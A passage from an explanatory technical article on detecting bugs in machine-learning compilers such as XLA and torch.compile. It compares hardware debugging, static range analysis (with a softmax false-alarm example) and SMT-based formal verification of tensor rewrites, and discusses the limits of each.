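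This kind of inspection needs hardware that lets a debugger stop the processor and read its registers. It also locates a bug only after a comparison with a reference has exposed it, so it would miss any bug that the reference shares.

### Analysis without running the program

Another approach is to analyse the code itself, which removes the need to find a failing input. One such tool, Phoenix, raised 36 alarms, of which 31 were real bugs. The other five were false, a rate of 14%, well above the 5% that Cano and colleagues consider unacceptable for automatic reports to compiler engineers.

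The softmax example shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. A simple analysis calculates the range of every value from the range of the inputs. If the inputs lie between −1000 and 1000, so does the largest input, m. Adding m to each input gives a range from −2000 to 2000, and the analysis correctly warns that the exponential may overflow. Subtracting m, as the correct softmax does, gives the same range, so the analysis raises a false alarm. To avoid this, the analysis must also record that no input is larger than m, which narrows the range to between −2000 and 0. Tracking such relations takes more computation, and an analysis can't track all of them. Ranges also don't reveal bugs such as a wrongly transposed matrix, which has plausible values in the wrong places.

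Formal verification tries to prove that a compiler's rewrite is correct for every input. TensorRight (2025), which Cano and colleagues cite, does this for tensor-graph rewrites using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. In the usual approach, the solver searches for an input on which the original and rewritten programs differ. If it proves that none exists, the rewrite is correct.

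The pass described earlier deletes two consecutive reorderings of a tensor's dimensions. If both move the first dimension to the end, the element at position (0, 0, 1) moves to (0, 1, 0) and then to (1, 0, 0), but deleting them leaves it at (0, 0, 1). A solver could return this element as a counterexample even if no test had used a three-dimensional tensor.

A proof about a program holds only for the model of arithmetic it assumes. In real arithmetic, the outputs of softmax add up to 1, so a verifier would accept the shortcut that changed the result of `floor` in `torch.compile`. Under exact floating-point rules, it would reject this shortcut, but also every harmless reordering of a sum. The same problem affects integers. XLA's method of writing to an array by comparing position labels is correct if the labels can be arbitrarily large, but wrong if they are stored in 8 bits.

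Verifiers also cover only the step that someone has specified. According to Zhou and colleagues, TrainVerify proves that a plan for splitting a model across devices is mathematically equivalent to the original model, but does not check the code that carries out the plan. Likewise, a faulty kernel generator can still produce wrong code from a verified rewrite. Cano and colleagues tested the whole path from graph to machine code on real hardware and found the largest share of XLA's bugs in its lowest layer. Researchers have begun to verify code generation as well, using the proof assistant Lean, but this requires defining precisely what each operation and instruction does, including any hardware behaviour that only a maintainer knows.
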